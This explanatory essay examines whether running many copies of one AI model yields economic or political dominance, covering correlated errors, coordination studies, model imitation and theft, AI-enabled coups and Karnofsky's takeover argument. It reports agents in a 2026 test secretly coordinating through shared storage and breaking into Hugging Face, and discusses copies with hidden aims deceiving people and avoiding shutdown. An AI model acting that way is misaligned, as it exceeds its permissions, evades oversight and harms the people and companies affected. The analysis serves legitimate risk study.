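Companies are building both specialist and general models, according to Brookings' *The myth of the monolith*. Whether specialists are worth combining depends on how good the general models are. A general model that scored 9 for both skills would have a competence of 9 and easily beat the combined specialists.

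### Copies that make the same mistakes

Organizations often ask several people to check an important decision because they tend to make different mistakes. If five doctors each misread 10% of heart scans and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if five copies of one model all misread the same 10% of scans, their majority vote will be wrong as often as a single copy.

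An owner can give the copies different instructions or information, so they won't always fail together. But even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A library of specialists would therefore need more variety than a set of adapters on one base model can provide.

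Shared errors also give a rival something to exploit. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program was a poor Go player overall, but it found a type of position that KataGo misjudged and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and beat a top Go program with it. Once someone finds such a weakness, they can use it against every copy until the developer fixes it, whereas a thousand human experts would rarely all fall for the same trick.

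A company made up of copies of one boss might have the same problem with its plans. Patel acknowledges that a firm's internal planning needs an outside check, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. If the firm grows too large, its managers may no longer know what customers want. He therefore doesn't think a single firm will inevitably absorb the whole economy.

### How well copies work together now

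Patel expects copies of an AI to communicate with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Current systems are far from this. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work or failed to check the results. Another 2025 study, by Yubin Kim and colleagues, found that adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the last.

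Those studies used models that developers have since surpassed. A more recent estimate, from September 2026, comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI. According to Imas and colleagues, Ord's results imply that a team's output grows in proportion to *m*^γ, where *m* is the number of agents and γ is between 0.48 and 0.68. If that held for large teams, a thousand agents would do about 28 to 110 times as much as one.

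This estimate applies to agents that work together on the same problem, not to separate jobs such as reading heart scans. Imas and colleagues add that it probably understates the value of a team, because a team can also finish sooner, and customers may pay a lot for that.

Training may not quickly teach agents to coordinate. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job. One of those researchers, Noam Brown, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and most of the rest to single agents that had become better at long tasks.

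Firms that use AI heavily haven't become giants so far. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups of the same age and have fewer layers of management. Their model predicts this when AI becomes more skilled but still coordinates poorly. The difference might also reflect the kinds of business these startups choose.

Agents can sometimes coordinate well without permission. In a July 2026 test of their hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The case also shows the danger of shared errors, since Imas and colleagues report that the agents' messages centered on false beliefs about how the test would be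 graded.

### Work that piles up after the copied step

Even if copies work well, bottlenecks elsewhere may delay their output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Somebody still had to decide what to build, test it and approve its release, and users had only so much time to try new software.

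Amdahl's law, which describes how much parallel work can speed up a job, gives a rough estimate of this effect. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have made up about 36% of the work of producing a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise the release rate by only about 56%. The real figure could differ a lot, because the 2.8 multiple is based on the largest increase in activity that the study found (180%), and some of the extra code may have been of little value.

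Fast work can also slow down later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects that began using Cursor, an AI coding tool. The projects added several times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after about two months. Automated checks found about 30% more potential problems in the code, which also became about 40% more complex. These changes lasted, and the researchers linked them to slower development afterwards.

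Copies might also take over testing and approval, and each step they took over would raise the limit. But the copies can't remove every bottleneck. A hospital with five hundred AI cardiologists may find far more patients who need heart surgery than its operating rooms can handle. Its advantage over other hospitals then depends on whether it can add operating rooms and surgeons faster than they can.

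### How rivals get the same skill

The simplest way for a rival to get a copied skill is to buy it. A developer that has spent heavily on an AI cardiologist will usually want to sell it to as many hospitals as possible. Each buyer gets better at reading scans, but none gains an advantage over the other buyers. The developer could instead open its own hospitals and keep the model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling to other hospitals and would have to learn how to run one.

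Competition among sellers can also push down the price of a copied skill. In the simulated freelance market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, agents that could see the previous round's winning prices undercut one another, so prices kept falling. They also spent less time improving their skills than agents in sealed bidding. Agents instructed to think about their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard instructions, but a competitor that obtains those instructions can copy them as easily as any other text.

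Rivals that can't buy the best model may soon be able to download one almost as good. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is for general ability, but to match a specialist, a rival would also need suitable training data, which could take much longer to collect.

Someone could also steal a model's weights. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways attackers could steal them.

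A developer can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves its servers. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, a thief needs 200 days to take a two-terabyte model. A 100-megabyte adapter would take about 15 minutes, and it is all the thief needs if the base model's weights are public.

A rival can also imitate a model without seeing its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The Heirloom system, which moved a person's habits from an old model to a new one, worked in much the same way. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained their own model, Alpaca, to follow instructions using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, at a total cost of less than $600.

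Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human judges but improved little at tasks that the examples didn't cover well. Imitation therefore threatens a specialized model more than a general one, because a rival can cover most of a narrow task with examples. Developers take the threat seriously. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

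### What rivals can't copy as easily

A rival with the same weights still needs chips to run them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Someone with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies.

Control of chips gives a bigger advantage in work that splits into separate jobs than in work that requires close cooperation. An owner with ten times as many copies can read ten times as many heart scans. On a joint research problem, Ord's range for γ implies that ten times as many agents get only about three to five times as much done, so a rival with a tenth of the copies would achieve between a fifth and a third as much.

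Private data can give a longer-lasting advantage than trained skill, as with the driving data in Patel's Tesla example. A hospital chain's records and its notes on how its hospitals work will still be useful after a competitor has bought the same AI cardiologist. The advantage is usually confined to one line of work, though, because ten years of heart scans are little help in running a bank or an army.

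An early lead can also have lasting value if the firm quickly turns it into another advantage, such as a customer base. Suppose one firm is the only one with a certain specialist for six months and wins 2% of the market's customers each month, for a total of 12%. If a quarter of those customers leave when rivals catch up, it keeps 9% of the market. With three years alone at the same rate, it would gain 72%. A lead of a few months is valuable, but it is unlikely to make a firm dominant unless customers can switch to it very quickly and find it hard to leave.

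AI research could be an exception. If copies of a model can design a better model, the leader can use that model to design the next one, and its lead may grow instead of shrinking. But researchers also need chips to test new designs, and rivals can learn from published results or hire people who know how the leader did it. The case for a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on whether the leader can improve faster than its methods spread.

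### A firm with many copies

A firm can own chips, sign contracts, lobby politicians and sue people who steal its model. These powers help it turn copied skill into wealth and influence. But it also has to obey governments, which can tax it, regulate it or break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911.

The British East India Company was a firm with its own army, and it ruled much of India under a British charter until the British government took over its territories in 1858. For a modern firm to gain similar power, governments would have to support it, depend on it or be unable to stop it. Having the best AI workers would make some governments depend on the firm, but it would also give them a strong reason to take control of it or build an alternative.

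A firm's owners may not fully control its copies either. Patel expects that in an automated company, the AI systems running the business will know everything about it, while shareholders will know almost nothing. Shareholders would still formally have the power to replace the management, but they would struggle to tell whether it was serving them or whether a replacement would be any better.

### A state with many copies

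A state has armed forces, courts and authority that most people recognize. It can force a firm to hand over a model, and it can block chip exports to other countries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times.

Copying could also change the balance of power inside a state. A ruler normally needs many officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and some may refuse an illegal one. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power by replacing these officials and soldiers. A developer might make the systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and every copy would have the same loyalty.

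This seems a more direct route to political power than winning a market. The group would already control institutions that people obey, and its copies wouldn't have to be better than human workers as long as they were good enough and didn't refuse. The group would still need AI that could do the work of soldiers and police, including physical work, and other parts of the government might notice the plan in time. Laws requiring independent checks of military AI, or several suppliers, would make such a takeover harder.

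Abroad, the state would face rivals with their own armies, AI systems and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. A country could become much richer through copied labor and still be unable to attack a nuclear power without risking its own destruction. It would need a way to neutralize those weapons, and having more skilled workers doesn't automatically provide one.

### An AI acting for itself

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can't own property, hold office or sign a contract in its own name, and nobody has a duty to obey it. To gain power for itself, it would have to work through people, companies or stolen accounts. It would therefore start from a weaker position than a firm or state with the same number of copies.

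Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI might overcome this weakness through numbers. He argued only that AI systems could defeat humanity if they wanted to, not that they would want to, and he didn't assume that they would be smarter than people.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. If training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or more than 300 million copies for a year each. He estimates that the creator of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies in this way.

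These copies could earn or steal money, rent more computers and do research to make themselves more efficient. They wouldn't need bodies at first, because they could pay, persuade or deceive people into acting for them. If they set up computers and equipment where people couldn't shut them down, they could keep growing in number. Karnofsky concludes that a population of AI systems comparable in size and skill to humanity would be a danger to civilization if it were hostile.

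Karnofsky's numbers are more plausible now than when he wrote, since Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run as many as 171 million agents. But these chips belong to many owners, who use them for other things and would notice if a large share of them stopped doing that work. Karnofsky's argument also applies only once agents can do what an employer expects from a person, and today's agents still fall short of that.

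The copies would also need a common aim. Identical weights don't guarantee one, because each copy acts on its own instructions and information. But if training gave a model a hidden aim, every copy might have it, and they might recognize one another as allies. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined an effort that nobody had asked them to make. However, they were trying to understand a test, and breaking into one company is very far from a coordinated attempt to take over the world.

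People could use their own AI copies to watch for an attack and respond to it. This defense would work best with models from different developers, since copies of the hostile model might join the attack. Different models could still share weaknesses if their training was similar, so a defender would have to test for this in advance.

Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as conditions for this kind of catastrophe. Copying mostly adds capability and persistence, since shutting down one copy leaves the others running. It doesn't by itself give the copies access to weapons or power stations. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people live in many places and can adapt, so an argument that AI could cause a disaster doesn't establish that it could kill everyone.

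People might also lose control without any attack. Institutions could hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until people had no realistic way to take them back. Delegation alone wouldn't cause this if people kept the right to decide and the means to replace the system. But if a hospital had stopped training cardiologists and every alternative supplier offered copies of the same model, the hospital could cancel its contract and still have nobody else to read the scans.
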